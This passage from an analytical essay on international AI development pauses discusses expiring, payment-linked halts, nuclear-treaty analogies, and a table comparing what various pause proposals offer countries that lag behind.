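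The form of the pause matters more here than the size of the payment. A ceiling requires less compensation than a standstill or an entry freeze, either of which could deprive a follower's laboratories of years of practice. In the bargaining example, a payment can make up for some of that loss, but only up to the 0.15 that the pause adds. If the follower values its industry at more than 0.15, no share will satisfy both sides.

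### Pauses that expire

Under a halt with no end date, a follower can't resume development until other countries agree. If the halt instead expired on a set date unless members renewed it, a leader that wanted a renewal would have to keep its promises. Countries without nuclear weapons had some leverage of this kind under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1995, when its members extended it indefinitely.

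Tying the halt's expiry to payment would protect a follower better. Suppose the halt runs for one year at a time and the leader pays for each year at the start. If a payment does not arrive, the follower can resume work immediately, and it has already been paid for every year it paused. The leader is also partly protected, because a follower caught training in secret would lose the next payment.

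A follower can use this freedom only if it still has researchers and working equipment. The leader would probably restart faster because it has more chips, and both would spend the last months preparing for the deadline. The pause might also end before anyone knew how to build more advanced AI safely, and then the race would resume.

In his account of Plan A, Alexander suggests that an expiry date sacrifices less safety than it seems to, because long agreements tend to collapse anyway. The main American and Russian nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, and by his count the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The plan's designers also assume that each country might hide 1.5% of its chips, and that better methods would eventually let people train dangerous models on modest hardware. They therefore want to use the time gained from the agreement within a decade or two. The draft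 treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date, but this makes it safer only if the treaty survives.

### Which pause proposals include such terms

Most pause proposals offer followers very little, apart from whatever time a ceiling gives them to catch up.

| Proposal | What would stop | What those behind would get |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's letter, 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Time to catch up |
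| Hausenloy and colleagues, 2023 | Large training runs outside one international laboratory | Discoveries, and later a share of profits |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Superintelligence | No terms |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Large training runs everywhere | Continued access to chips and permitted AI, but no money or technology |
| Sanders's data-centre bill, 2026 | New American data centres | Nothing for other countries; a share of AI wealth for Americans |
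| Anthropic's conditions for a joint pause, 2026 | Frontier development by all who join | No sharing terms |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Anything above a rising ceiling | Published research, access to models, data centres and a share of wealth |

The proposals with real terms for followers come from researchers, while those from a senator and a leading company include none for other countries. Governments that might later want a pause could start sharing now because, according to *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a record of kept promises is one of the best ways to make new promises believable. The United States has shared little so far. Between 2020 and 2023 its export bank approved nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI, and in 2024 Washington announced $100 million in pledges for AI in developing countries. By comparison, Dennis and colleagues expected a single large training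 run to cost as much as $1 billion by 2027.
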